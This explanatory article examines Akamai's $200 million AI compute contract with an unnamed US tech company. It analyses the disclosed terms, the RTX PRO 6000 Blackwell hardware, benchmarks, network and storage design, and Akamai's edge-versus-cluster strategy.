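# Akamai's $200 million AI compute contract with an unnamed US technology company

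## What did Akamai announce, and when?

Akamai Technologies is an American company that sells content delivery, cybersecurity and cloud computing to other businesses. In February 2026 it announced that a major US technology company, which it did not name, had promised to spend about $200 million over four years on Akamai's cloud, most of it on a service for running artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 5 March 2026 Akamai added that the customer would get several thousand NVIDIA Blackwell chips, joined into one cluster in one data center, along with other cloud services. The contract was Akamai's largest for computing at the time.

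### Akamai's business

Akamai, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has been in business since 1998. Its original product is a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers in many places that hold copies of web content close to users, so the content owner's machines do not have to answer every request. According to Akamai's *Annual Report 2025*, the network had more than 4,300 sites at the end of that year, in about 700 cities and over 130 countries. Computing done in many such sites near users, instead of in a few large data centers, is called "edge" computing.

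Delivery is no longer the biggest part of the company. In its results for 2025, Akamai (2026) reported total revenue of $4.208 billion from three lines of business:

| Line of business | Revenue in 2025 | Share of total | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $2.243 billion | 53% | +10% |
| Delivery | $1.257 billion | 30% | −5% |
| Cloud computing | $708 million | 17% | +12% |
| Cloud Infrastructure Services (part of cloud computing) | $314 million | 7% | +36% |

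Delivery revenue has been falling for some time (it was $1.542 billion in 2023), mainly because customers negotiate lower prices when they renew. Akamai's managers emphasize most the growth in the last row, Cloud Infrastructure Services (CIS), which covers rented computing and storage and includes the $200 million contract. The rest of cloud computing consists of older add-on products, such as tools for directing web traffic.

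Akamai entered this business by buying Linode, which sold "infrastructure as a service", meaning that customers rent computing and storage and run their own software on it. On 15 February 2022 Akamai (2022) agreed to pay about $900 million for Linode, which Christopher Aker had founded 19 years earlier. Akamai expected Linode to bring in about $100 million of revenue that year. Akamai (2022) confirmed that the purchase closed on 21 March. Akamai said the purchase allowed it to offer computing "from cloud to edge".

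Ed McGowan, Akamai's chief financial officer, spoke at a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026. MarketBeat's *Akamai Technologies Highlights $400M Cloud Run Rate, Edge AI Inference Push* is a machine-written summary of that talk, so its details deserve some caution. According to the summary, McGowan described customers who wanted to run their own code with full control of the machine, which Akamai's existing edge products did not allow. Akamai also relied heavily on other companies' clouds and wanted to move that work onto its own. The move does seem to have saved money. Data Center Dynamics reported in early 2025 that chief executive Tom Leighton put the savings at more than $100 million a year.

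In October 2025, Akamai launched Inference Cloud, its service for running AI models on GPUs. By November it had installed GPUs in 17 cities, according to Fierce Network's *Akamai inks $200M GPU deal with major tech co*.

### GPUs, clusters, inference and commitments

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. GPUs suit AI models because running a model mostly requires a huge number of multiplications, many of which can happen at the same time. A GPU cluster is a set of many GPU servers joined by a fast network and shared storage so that they can work on the same tasks. A thousand GPUs spread across twenty cities would not be a cluster in this sense, because data would take too long to travel between them.

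Inference means running a trained model to answer requests, such as a question put to a chatbot. Training is the earlier, separate job of making the model. Post-training, which comes between the two, is further training that adapts a trained model, for example to a company's own documents.

A commitment is a customer's contractual promise to spend at least a stated sum over a stated period. A customer who uses more than planned will pay more. Akamai can count the money as revenue only when it provides the service, so it will record the revenue from a commitment announced in early 2026 over several years.

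Akamai has usually sold computing by the hour or, for AI models, by the token (a fragment of text, often a word or part of one). In 2026, it began offering whole GPU clusters on multi-year contracts.

### The earnings call of 19 February 2026

Akamai first announced the contract on its *AKAM Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), where Leighton described a four-year, $200 million commitment from "a major U.S. tech company at the forefront of the AI revolution". McGowan said the customer had committed to a minimum of approximately $200 million, a "large majority" of it for Akamai Inference Cloud and the rest for other CIS products. He added that it was Akamai's largest compute contract so far and that revenue would start in the fourth quarter of 2026.

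Analysts asked about the delay of more than half a year. McGowan said that Akamai still had to order the chips, find space for them and install them, and the customer would then run its own tests before a full launch. He expected revenue after that to be "fairly even", and perhaps higher if the customer's usage grew. He also said that the buyer already bought delivery and security services from Akamai, and that the contract was in addition to that business.

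Nobody at Akamai said on the call what the customer would run, and Leighton described the contract only as a "large AI use case". Inference Cloud is a product, and Leighton listed post-training among the things customers want it for, so "a large majority for Inference Cloud" does not necessarily mean a large majority for inference. Inference is still the most likely main use, given the product's name and the way Akamai sells it.

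Akamai gave much less detail in its annual report for 2025. In a passage on spending plans, it mentioned support for "a new enterprise cloud computing customer", presumably this one, but did not give a name or a sum.

Spread evenly, the $200 million contract is worth $50 million a year, or about 16% of CIS revenue in 2025 and 1.2% of Akamai's total revenue. That is small for the company as a whole but a lot for the cloud business to get from one buyer. According to MarketBeat's summary, McGowan said the top CIS customers spend around $2 million a month, less than half this contract's average. The contract is also twice the size of the $100 million cloud deal Akamai signed about a year earlier.

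The contract adds little to 2026 revenue, however. Even if the customer paid the full rate from October 1, it would bring in only $12.5 million that year. McGowan forecast on the call that CIS would grow by 45% to 50% in 2026, which works out to $141 million to $157 million of extra revenue. The contract could therefore supply less than a tenth of that growth.

### The press release of 5 March 2026

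Akamai issued two press releases about Blackwell GPUs within three days. On 3 March, Akamai (2026) announced that it was acquiring "thousands" of the chips for its worldwide network. On 5 March, *Akamai Discloses Technical Details on AI Cluster Deal* (Akamai, 2026) described the "multi-thousand" GPU cluster that the customer would rent. The two quantities overlap, since Leighton had said in February that this customer would take part of the new capacity. Akamai gave no exact figure for either, but adding them together would probably count many of the same chips twice.

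The 5 March release ends with a note to investors that Akamai had already disclosed information about the agreement on the February call. The financial news therefore dates from 19 February, and March added the hardware. Most of the text can be sorted into contract terms, technical description and promotion:

| Statement in the release | Kind | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Four years, $200 million | Contract term | The February figure, now without "minimum" and "approximately" |
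| The customer will use a cluster of several thousand Blackwell GPUs in a data center | Contract term | One cluster at one site, with no exact number and no place |
| The customer will also use other cloud infrastructure services | Contract term | Part of the money buys something besides the cluster |
| The data center has efficient, high-density power | Technical description | Many power-hungry servers fit in a small space; no figure |
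| The GPUs are the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | Technical description | The exact model |
| The network is a lossless Ethernet design, and the servers share fast parallel storage | Technical description | The general design, without suppliers or speeds |
| The cluster is among the world's largest of its kind | Promotion | A ranking with no number and no list behind it |
| The deal underscores enterprise demand for Akamai's platform | Promotion | One customer signed one contract |
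| The commitment is a "powerful validation" of Akamai's strategy | Promotion | The opinion of Adam Karon, the executive who runs the cloud business |
| Akamai has 41 data centers for its cloud and launched Inference Cloud in October 2025 | Company background | Nothing about this contract |

Karon called the cluster "dedicated", which would mean that Akamai reserves the machines for this one customer. That sounds like a contract term and fits everything else Akamai disclosed, but it appears only in a promotional quotation. Karon also spoke of "predictable, reliable performance". Cloud contracts often back such words with a guaranteed level of service and a refund if the provider misses it, but Akamai mentioned neither. The claim that storage allows "linear scalability", meaning that performance grows in proportion to the equipment, is a design aim, and the release contains no measurement to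 support it.

Even if the claim about size is true, it may not mean much, because Akamai compared this cluster only with others that use the same GPU model.

Akamai also changed how it described the use of the compute. In February it emphasized Inference Cloud. In the March release it described the deal as "high-performance AI compute" and referred to the "entire AI lifecycle", which includes development as well as deployment. The word "inference" appears only in the release's company background paragraph. Akamai also left out commercial terms it had given on the February call, namely the split between Inference Cloud and other services and the date when revenue would start.

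Websites kept repeating the March release for months. Fierce Network, which covers the telecoms industry, ran a short item that quoted it. The Indian trade site Digital Terminal reprinted it almost word for word, with no new facts, under the title *Akamai Discloses Details Of $200 Million AI Cluster Deal*. The news app Inshorts picked it up from Digital Terminal on 6 May 2026. Its item, *Akamai reveals $200M AI cluster deal with US Tech firm* (2026), still called the agreement "recent", the word Akamai had used in March. These later reports describe the March disclosure and are not evidence of a second contract.

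Akamai signed two other contracts that could be confused with this one because of their timing, and the quickest way to tell the three apart is by value. On 7 May, one day after the Inshorts item, Akamai (2026) announced that a US developer of leading AI models had committed $1.8 billion over seven years. On 24 September, Akamai signed an $11.6 billion contract with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models (KSL, *Akamai signs $11.6 billion cloud deal with Anthropic*).

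### What Akamai withheld

Companies seldom publish their customer contracts in full, and some of the silence here was not Akamai's choice alone. When an analyst asked about the buyer in February, McGowan replied that Akamai was "not at liberty to disclose who it is". After both announcements, these points were still missing:

- The customer's name. Akamai said only that it is a major US technology company, active in AI and already a customer.
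- The exact number of GPUs. "Multi-thousand" fits 2,000 as well as 9,000.
- The site. Akamai named no city, state or data center operator.
- The power capacity, which would have allowed outsiders to estimate the number of chips.
- The price per GPU. Dividing $200 million by the number of chips does not work, because the number is unknown and so is the share of the money that pays for other services.
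- The exit terms: whether the customer may leave early, what it would then owe, and what happens if Akamai delivers late.

The exit terms may be the most important item on this list for investors. If the customer stops after two years, Akamai will already have bought the hardware, and those terms will determine how much of the $200 million minimum it can still collect.

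## What hardware does the customer get, and what is it good for?

The customer gets several thousand NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition GPUs, a network that joins them, and shared storage. These GPUs are good at running AI models that fit on one card or in one server, and can also fine-tune them. They are a poor choice for training a very large model from scratch, mainly because the cards have no direct links to each other.

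### The GPU

Blackwell is a generation of NVIDIA chips that ranges from gaming cards up to the B200 and GB200, which AI companies use in their largest data centers. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition is somewhere in the middle of that range. The card is about 27 centimeters long and plugs into a standard server slot. NVIDIA sells it for graphics and video as well as AI, and it has four sockets for monitors.

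NVIDIA's data sheet lists 96 GB of memory per card and a memory bandwidth of 1,597 GB per second, which is the rate at which the chip can read that memory. The memory is GDDR7, which gaming cards also use, and its chips sit on the board around the GPU. The B200 and GB200 instead use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose chips sit in stacks right next to the GPU. This leaves room for many more wires to the GPU. HBM is therefore faster, but it is also more expensive.

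NVIDIA gives the card's peak speed as 4 petaflops, or 4,000 trillion operations per second, in FP4, a format that stores each number in 4 bits. Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory and move faster, usually with a small loss of accuracy. The 4-petaflop figure appears to assume "sparsity", meaning that half of the model's numbers are zeros in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. HMC Tech's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Full Specs* lists 3.74 petaflops with sparsity and 1.87 without. The lower figure is more realistic because most models don't have that pattern of zeros.

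Each card draws up to 600 watts, though NVIDIA says the limit can be set as low as 400. A thousand cards at full power need 0.6 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. The cards can be cooled with air. StorageReview's *HPE ProLiant DL380a Gen12 Review* describes an air-cooled server that holds up to eight of them. NVIDIA's GB200 racks need liquid cooling, which many older data centers cannot supply.

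Inside a server, the cards communicate through PCIe, the general-purpose connection that computers also use for drives and network cards. The B200 and GB200 have NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs, but the data sheet for the RTX PRO 6000 does not list it. AMAX (2024), a server maker, put NVLink's bandwidth at more than 14 times that of PCIe.

The next table compares the three chips. The B200 and GB200 columns are based on NVIDIA's figures for an eight-GPU server and a 72-GPU rack, respectively, divided by the number of GPUs in each.

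| Per GPU | RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | B200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB GDDR7 | 180 GB HBM3e | 186 GB HBM3e |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| FP4 speed without sparsity | about 1.9 petaflops | 9 petaflops | 10 petaflops |
| Connection to other GPUs | PCIe, about 0.13 TB/s | NVLink, 1.8 TB/s | NVLink, 1.8 TB/s |
| GPUs that NVLink joins | none | 8 | 72 |

The B200 has almost twice the memory and about five times the bandwidth and arithmetic speed. The gap in the connections is much larger.

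These chips all predate Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, which is moving into full production. NVIDIA lists 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth for each Rubin GPU, almost 14 times that of the RTX PRO 6000. Akamai expected revenue from the contract to start only in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the customer will probably spend most of the four years on hardware at least one generation old. That is common with rented GPUs, and older chips can still be good value for inference.

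### When the missing links matter

If a model fits on one card, the lack of NVLink hardly matters. The operator puts a full copy of the model on every card, and each card handles its own requests, so the cards exchange almost no data.

Splitting a small model across several GPUs is often wasteful, even with NVLink. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), produced only 12% to 30% more output on eight data-center GPUs than on one. The paper recommends running separate copies of the model instead. A 70-billion-parameter model produced 2.5 times as much output on eight GPUs as on one. Splitting a model can still make sense when each user needs a faster answer.

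A model too big for one card has to be split across several. Each card usually holds a slice of every layer, and the cards have to combine their partial results at each layer, for every token, which makes PCIe a bottleneck. According to Sheppard (2026), in *Why GPU Card Counts Matter for Real AI Workloads*, one card can hold a 70-billion-parameter model at FP4, while Qwen3-Coder-480B, with 480 billion parameters, needs about 320 GB and therefore four cards. At that size, Sheppard writes, NVIDIA's older H100 and H200 chips with NVLink produce roughly 30% to 50% more output. This is a notable concession, because Sheppard works in product marketing at Akamai.

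Cheaper Blackwell cards without NVLink show the same weakness. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that splitting models over two gaming cards gave 1.14 to 1.57 times the speed of one. The main benefit of the second card was extra memory, which allowed longer prompts.

Training a large model is much harder on this hardware. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes for each parameter: the parameter itself, the latest correction to it, and running averages of earlier corrections. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1,120 GB. Eight B200s have 1,440 GB in total, so the job barely fits in one server. Eight RTX PRO 6000 cards have 768 GB, so the same job needs at least two servers.

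The GPUs also have to share their corrections after every training step. At 2 bytes per correction, each GPU sends about 140 GB, which at full speed takes about 2.2 seconds over PCIe and 0.16 seconds over NVLink. Engineers can hide part of the delay by sending some corrections while the GPUs are still calculating others, but the rest recurs at every step, and a long training run has hundreds of thousands of steps. NVLink connects only 8 or 72 GPUs, so larger groups of B200s or GB200s also depend on the data center's network.

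Many fine-tuning methods freeze the original model and train only a small set of added parameters, which takes far less memory and communication than training the whole model. NVIDIA lists fine-tuning among the card's intended uses, and Akamai advertises the card for fine-tuning and other post-training.

### How fast can one card answer?

A simple calculation gives a good idea of the card's speed. A model with 70 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up

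70 billion × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 35 GB.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read all of the parameters from memory. Bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling for a single user:

1,597 GB per second ÷ 35 GB per token ≈ 46 tokens per second.

That is around 35 English words per second, much faster than anyone reads. It can still be slow for a program that has to write thousands of tokens before its next action. A B200, with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth, can generate at most about 229 tokens per second with the same model.

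The real ceiling is a little lower because FP4 models also store scaling factors, which set the actual size of each small group of numbers. In NVIDIA's version, these raise the total to about 39 GB and lower the ceiling to 41 tokens per second. Some techniques can exceed this ceiling. In "speculative decoding", a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the GPU has less to read.

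When a GPU serves only one user, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time because data arrives from memory too slowly. If 100 people use the model at once, the GPU can read each parameter once and use it for all 100. This is called batching, and it greatly increases total output.

Each user does add some reading, however, because the GPU keeps notes on every conversation (the "KV cache") and goes through them for each new token. For a model with the design of Llama 3 70B, a conversation of 2,000 tokens needs about 0.33 GB if the notes use 8 bits per number. The ceilings for one card are then:

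| Users at once | Data to read per token | Ceiling per user | Ceiling in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 GB | 45 tokens/s | 45 tokens/s |
| 10 | 38 GB | 42 tokens/s | 420 tokens/s |
| 100 | 68 GB | 24 tokens/s | 2,400 tokens/s |
| 180 | 94 GB | 17 tokens/s | 3,100 tokens/s |

With 100 users, each person gets about half the speed of a lone user, but the card produces more than 50 times as much text in total. The memory fills up at around 180 users, before the card reaches its arithmetic limit. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so 1.87 petaflops would be enough for around 13,000 tokens per second. Longer conversations fill the memory with fewer users, which is one reason benchmarks of the same card can differ so much.

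### Published benchmarks

Fsas Technologies' *LLM Inference Performance Benchmark* (2026) is the most useful test of this card. Fsas, a Fujitsu company that sells servers, put one card in one of its own machines and ran several Mistral models with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models. It used random text as prompts and simulated from 1 to as many as 512 simultaneous users. The short test used prompts and answers of 256 tokens each, and the long test used 2,000-token prompts and 1,024-token answers. The ceilings in this table come from the same division as above.

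| Model | Bits per parameter | Ceiling for one user | Best speed for one user | Peak total, short test | Peak total, long test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 14 billion | 8 | 114 tokens/s | 87.5 | 11,068 | 3,562 |
| Mistral Small 3.1, 24 billion | 8 | 67 tokens/s | 56.0 | 6,503 | 2,394 |
| Mistral Small 3.2, 24 billion | 16 | 33 tokens/s | 31.4 | 2,873 | 935 |

The card reached 77% to 94% of the ceiling, so memory bandwidth does seem to be the limit for a single user. Peak output fell by about two thirds in the long test, so the 11,068 figure is not a useful guide for planning a service with long prompts.

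Akamai published a test in October 2025, when it launched Inference Cloud. It ran a model with 49 billion parameters on one card in Los Angeles, with 200 tokens each for the prompt and the answer. At FP4, one user got about 30 tokens per second, and 100 users got 3,030 in total. Going to 200 users raised the total only to 3,855 and the wait for the first token from 0.09 to 3.7 seconds.

The single-user result is oddly low. At 4 bits this model takes up 24.5 GB, so memory bandwidth limits a single user to 65 tokens per second, yet each of the 100 simultaneous users got the same speed as the lone user. Something other than memory bandwidth probably slowed the single-user test.

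Akamai's headline from this test was that the card had up to 1.63 times the throughput of an H100, NVIDIA's main data-center chip of the previous generation. The comparison is weak, because Akamai ran its own card in its own data center and the H100 on LaunchPad, a test service that NVIDIA operates. Akamai also tried the RTX PRO 6000 on LaunchPad, and those results are much less flattering:

| GPU | Number format | Location | Total with 100 users |
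|---|---|---|---|
| RTX PRO 6000 | FP4 | Akamai, Los Angeles | 3,030 tokens/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | FP4 | LaunchPad | 1,849 tokens/s |
| RTX PRO 6000 | FP8 (8 bits) | LaunchPad | 1,040 tokens/s |
| H100 | FP8 (8 bits) | LaunchPad | 1,863 tokens/s |

On LaunchPad, the two chips tied when the RTX PRO 6000 used FP4, and the H100 was 79% faster when both used FP8. The RTX PRO 6000 was 1.64 times faster in Los Angeles than on LaunchPad, which is enough to explain the whole advantage in Akamai's headline figure. On LaunchPad, it was clearly faster only in producing the first token, which took 0.34 seconds at FP4, compared with 1.6 seconds on the H100. Akamai's other headline number, 24,240 tokens per second for a server, is the result for one card multiplied by eight.

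Sheppard repeated the 1.63 figure in a March 2026 article, which also gives a much smaller lead over the H100, 3,140 tokens per second against 2,987, without describing the test. Overall, the two chips seem roughly equal for inference when the RTX PRO 6000 can use FP4, which is a respectable result given its slower memory.

StorageReview tested larger models on a server with four cards. Llama 2 70B, split over all four, produced 33 tokens per second for one user. If the model ran at 16 bits, as seems likely, each card held 35 GB, so the ceiling was again 46 tokens per second. Communication over PCIe presumably accounts for some of the shortfall. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is bigger but ran much faster, at 176 tokens per second on two cards. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token.

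With many users, StorageReview's four cards reached 4,016 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120B, or about 1,000 per card. *MLPerf® Inference v6.0*, from the cloud company Nebius, reports 87,444 for the same model on eight B200s, or about 10,900 per GPU. MLPerf is an industry benchmark with common rules. The two tests differ too much for this elevenfold gap to show how much faster a B200 is. Companies tune their MLPerf entries carefully, while StorageReview ran a general-purpose test with at most 64 requests at a time in its reported gpt-oss results, and its totals also seem to include prompt tokens. The specifications suggest a gap of about five times when the model does not have to be split.

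Besides running language models, the hardware can analyze images. *How Harmonic Proved High-Performance AI Inference on Akamai GPUs* (Cook, 2026) describes a trial in which Harmonic, a video technology company, analyzed 300 images in under a minute with a 3-billion-parameter model. The model took up less than 10% of the GPU's memory. Cook gave neither the size of the images nor the number of cards, so it is hard to judge whether the analysis was fast. The trial does show that some customers need only a fraction of a card. NVIDIA's design lets an operator divide one card into four separate parts with 24 GB each.

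### The network

Akamai described the network as "non-blocking" and "lossless" Ethernet. Ethernet is the ordinary technology for connecting computers in offices and data centers, and both terms describe ways to make it suitable for GPUs.

A non-blocking network has enough capacity for all servers to send at full speed at once. If 32 servers each connect to a switch at 400 gigabits per second, they can together send 12,800 gigabits per second, so the switch needs that much capacity toward the rest of the network. With half that, the network would be "oversubscribed" by two to one. Oversubscription saves money and works well if the servers are rarely busy at the same moment. Introl's *NVMe-oF Implementation*, for example, describes storage for 100,000 GPUs with two-to-one oversubscription at the lower switches and a non-blocking layer above them. In AI training, however, all GPUs tend to send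 at once.

Lossless means that the switches do not drop data when they are busy. An ordinary Ethernet switch holds waiting packets in a small memory, the buffer, and drops new packets when the buffer is full. The sender then has to resend them. This delay hardly matters for a web page, but in a training run every GPU waits until the last one has its data, so one late packet can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

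Akamai has not explained how it prevents losses, but the usual method works like this:

1. When a queue in a switch starts to grow, the switch marks the packets that pass through it.
2. The receiving network card sees the marks and sends a warning back to the sender.
3. The sender slows down, and speeds up again when the warnings stop.
4. If the buffer still comes close to full, the switch tells the device before it to pause for a moment.

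The first three steps are congestion control. The pause is a last resort that good operators try to avoid, because one paused switch can quickly hold up others behind it.

Traffic can also pile up on one cable while others are almost empty. Everpure's *Infrastructure Is the New Accelerator* explains that standard Ethernet assigns each stream of data to a path by a fixed formula, regardless of how busy the path is, so two huge streams can end up on the same cable. Networks for AI often spread the packets of one stream over several paths and avoid the busy ones. The problem is real, though Everpure sells storage and has an interest in making ordinary networks look bad.

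Akamai also equips Inference Cloud with BlueField-3 data processing units (DPUs) and may well use them in this cluster too. A DPU is a network card with its own processor. CoreWeave, another cloud company that rents out the RTX PRO 6000, says the DPU takes over network tasks from the server's main processor and helps keep customers' traffic separate.

The network design suggests that some of the customer's work will involve many servers at once, such as post-training or running very large models. Running a separate copy of a small model on each card would hardly require such a good network.

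### The storage

GPUs need storage for models, training data and saved results. An ordinary file server becomes a bottleneck when thousands of GPUs request data at the same time. If 4,000 GPUs each loaded the 35 GB model from above, a single server with a 400-gigabit connection would need about 47 minutes to send the total of 140 terabytes.

A parallel file system avoids this by splitting files into pieces and spreading them over many servers, so a GPU server can read from all of them at once. DDN, which sells such a system, says client machines can both read and write this way. The operator can increase speed by adding storage servers, as long as the network can keep up.

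WEKA's *From DGX to GB200 and Beyond* recommends about 1 GB per second for each Blackwell GPU, or 4.6 terabytes per second for 4,608 GPUs. At that rate, every GPU in the example could load its model in 35 seconds. The recommendation is for faster Blackwell chips, and WEKA sells storage, so a lower rate may be enough for the customer.

The last item in Akamai's description, NVMe-over-Fabric, concerns the flash drives in those storage servers. NVMe is the standard way for a computer to send commands to a modern flash drive, normally one inside the same machine. NVMe-over-Fabric sends the same commands across the network, so a server can use a distant drive with only a small added delay. Many servers can then share a pool of drives instead of leaving space unused in each machine. The parallel file system organizes the files, and NVMe-over-Fabric moves the data to and from the drives quickly.

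Several suppliers sell this combination. Supermicro's *Unlocking Petascale Storage I/O in Multi-Tenant AI Environments* (2026) describes one version, which uses IBM's parallel file system, NVMe drives and NVIDIA's Spectrum-X Ethernet. Akamai's system could be similar, but nothing in its description is unique to these products.

### Is it one of the world's largest clusters?

Akamai claimed that the cluster is one of the world's largest with the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition. This is plausible because the card has been on the market only since 2025 and companies that build very large clusters usually choose chips with NVLink, so few other large clusters may use it. No public ranking exists to check the claim against.

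Several thousand of these cards do not make an unusually large AI cluster. In 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on more than 16,000 H100s, and Elon Musk's xAI opened a cluster in Memphis with 100,000. NVIDIA assumes a cluster of 32,768 GPUs when it compares the training speed of its chips.

The GPU count makes Akamai's cluster look more powerful than it is, because each card can do much less computation than a B200 or GB200. At FP4 without sparsity, 2,000 cards would have about the same arithmetic speed as 5 of NVIDIA's 72-GPU GB200 racks, and 9,000 cards would match about 23. The gap is smaller for memory, where 2,000 cards would have as much as about 14 racks and 9,000 as much as about 64. For a customer that wants to run many copies of medium-sized models, that memory may matter more than having one of the largest clusters.

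## Why does a company known for distributed servers sell a cluster in one data center?

Akamai sells the cluster because some AI work needs many GPUs in the same building, and the customers who do that work often sign large, long contracts. But its marketing is mostly about being close to users. In its November results, Akamai (2025) quoted Leighton on "moving AI inference from the core to the edge", where "core" means large data centers. Four months later, Akamai said the GPUs for its largest computing contract were in "a data center". Only the customer's other, unnamed cloud services run on Akamai's "distributed cloud platform".

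### The layers of Akamai's network

Akamai's announcements contain several different numbers of locations, which are easy to mix up:

| What Akamai counts | Number | What runs there |
|---|---|---|
| Edge sites | more than 4,300 at the end of 2025 | Content delivery, security and small programs |
| Cloud data centers | 41 in March 2026 | Rented computing and storage |
| Cities with Blackwell GPUs | about 20 in February 2026 | AI models |
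| This customer's cluster | 1 | The customer's own AI work |

The edge sites are by far the most numerous, but they can do the least. According to Akamai, they support "serverless" applications, in which the customer supplies a small program and Akamai runs it wherever a request comes in. This works well for redirecting a visitor or adapting a web page, but not for running a language model with 35 GB of parameters.

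Akamai built up its cloud data centers from Linode. Its core regions offer all the cloud services, and smaller "distributed locations" bring computing to areas with few other options.

Akamai has GPUs in twenty cities, about 3% of the 700 or so where it has equipment. *NVIDIA, Telecom Leaders Build AI Grids to Optimize Inference on Distributed Networks*, a post by Atri on NVIDIA's blog, obscures this by describing Akamai as expanding Inference Cloud across more than 4,400 edge locations with thousands of GPUs. If every site got some of those GPUs, most would have only one or two, and none would be left for a cluster.

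### Akamai Inference Cloud

Akamai launched Inference Cloud on 28 October 2025, with a target of 20 initial locations (Akamai, 2025). At the time, Leighton talked about putting AI's decision-making in "thousands of locations around the world". But Akamai already planned to run only routine requests at the edge and to send "sophisticated reasoning" to centralized AI factories, NVIDIA's term for large data centers full of GPUs. A big cluster was therefore not a complete change of direction.

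On Akamai's February call, Leighton said customers could pay for the service in Akamai's usual way, by the token or by the hour for a virtual machine, which is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. Customers who rent by the hour pay for the machine even when it is idle, whereas Akamai bears that cost when they pay by the token.

The other way is to reserve a cluster of hundreds or thousands of GPUs "in certain locations" on a long contract, as the $200 million customer did. McGowan said early interest came mostly from customers who wanted guaranteed capacity for several years, which he called "obviously a better model". It is safer for Akamai because the customer has to pay for the GPUs even if it doesn't use them.

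Leighton also said that trial customers had taken practically all the GPUs in the first 20 cities before the service was generally available. Akamai planned to increase capacity about tenfold as part of a $250 million investment. The sellout is less impressive because the first deployment was probably small. If the "thousands" of GPUs Akamai bought means 2,000 to 9,000, and that is ten times the original number, the first 20 cities had 200 to 900 GPUs in total, or an average of 10 to 45 per city.

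An analyst asked how many locations would have GPUs by the end of 2026. Leighton did not expect many more than 20, but said the existing ones would become "a lot larger" so that Akamai could sell clusters. The expansion would therefore add many GPUs without putting them much closer to users.

### AI Grid

On 16 March 2026, eleven days after the press release about the cluster, Akamai (2026) announced a system for distributing AI requests over its network. The system follows NVIDIA's AI Grid design for connecting GPUs at many sites so that an operator can run them as one system. Atri lists six companies that are building or exploring such grids, and Akamai is the only one that is not a telecoms or cable company.

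As Akamai and NVIDIA describe it, the system works roughly like this:

1. A request arrives at a nearby edge site, which checks whether it can reuse a stored answer. With "semantic caching", the wording does not have to match, so someone who types "I forgot my password" can get the stored answer to "How do I reset my password?"
2. If no stored answer fits, the control software picks a model and a place to run it, based on distance, cost and which GPUs are free.
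3. The software prefers a GPU that already holds the KV cache for the conversation, because that GPU does not have to process the earlier text again.
4. The heaviest work, such as post-training and running large models, goes to the big GPU clusters.

Stored answers can save a lot of computing for a help desk that gets the same questions every day, but they are of little use for a programming assistant because almost every request is different.

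Karon conceded in the announcement that centralized infrastructure would "continue to deliver the best tokenomics" for training and for the most advanced models. "Tokenomics" here means mainly the cost and speed of producing tokens. The same release places Akamai's clusters of several thousand GPUs in the "core", as a complement to the edge.

Further down, however, it describes the $200 million cluster as in a data center "at the metro edge", which usually means in or near a large city. Even if the label is accurate, the cluster would be close only to people in that one city.

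### Why keep the GPUs together?

A model that is too big for one card shows the problem most clearly. Suppose an operator splits a model with 70 billion parameters between two cities 300 km apart, with a slice of every layer in each city. Such a model has about 80 layers, and the GPUs usually have to combine their results twice per layer, or 160 times for each token. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so each exchange takes at least 1.5 milliseconds (ms):

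160 exchanges × 1.5 ms = 240 ms per token ≈ 4 tokens per second.

A single RTX PRO 6000 generates up to 46 tokens per second with the same model at 4 bits. Engineers can split models in ways that need fewer exchanges, but they would need a very good reason to do so across cities.

Small models are also cheaper to run in one place, because of batching. By the calculation in the previous section, one card can produce up to 2,400 tokens per second for 100 users, but only 420 for 10 users. If the 100 users are spread evenly across ten cities and each city has its own card, the operator needs ten cards instead of one. Users get their text faster, at 42 tokens per second instead of 24, but each card produces less than a fifth as much.

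Demand also rises and falls over the day. GPUs in Tokyo may be idle while those in New York are overloaded. A central cluster can serve both cities in turn. An AI Grid can send New York's overflow to Tokyo, but those requests then lose the benefit of a nearby GPU.

The main obstacle for AI Grids, according to ABI Research's *NVIDIA Launches AI Grid Initiative with AT&T, Comcast, and Other Major Telcos*, is that operators have to pay for hardware, cooling and upgrades at many sites, and they lose money if the GPUs do not have steady work. Akamai avoids much of this risk when one customer reserves a whole cluster.

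### How much delay does distance add?

The usual argument for the edge is latency, the time a user waits for a response. In its 3 March release, Akamai cited an MIT Technology Review report that 56% of organizations see latency as the main barrier to using AI at scale. Akamai also advertised up to 2.5 times less latency than large conventional clouds, but didn't describe a test. The wait consists mainly of the time data spends crossing the network and the time the model takes to produce a response, and a nearby data center shortens only the network time.

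Consider a user in New York. Boston is about 300 km away and Los Angeles about 4,000 km. The shortest possible round trips are

2 × 300 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 3 ms

2 × 4,000 km ÷ 200 km per ms = 40 ms.

Real trips take longer, sometimes twice as long, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds its own delays. The difference of 37 ms is then easy to compare with the time to the first token in Akamai's own tests of the RTX PRO 6000 from October 2025:

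| Test | Time to first token | With 300 km | With 4,000 km | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akamai, 100 users | 90 ms | 93 ms | 130 ms | 40% |
| LaunchPad, 100 users | 340 ms | 343 ms | 380 ms | 11% |
| Akamai, 200 users | 3,700 ms | 3,703 ms | 3,740 ms | 1% |

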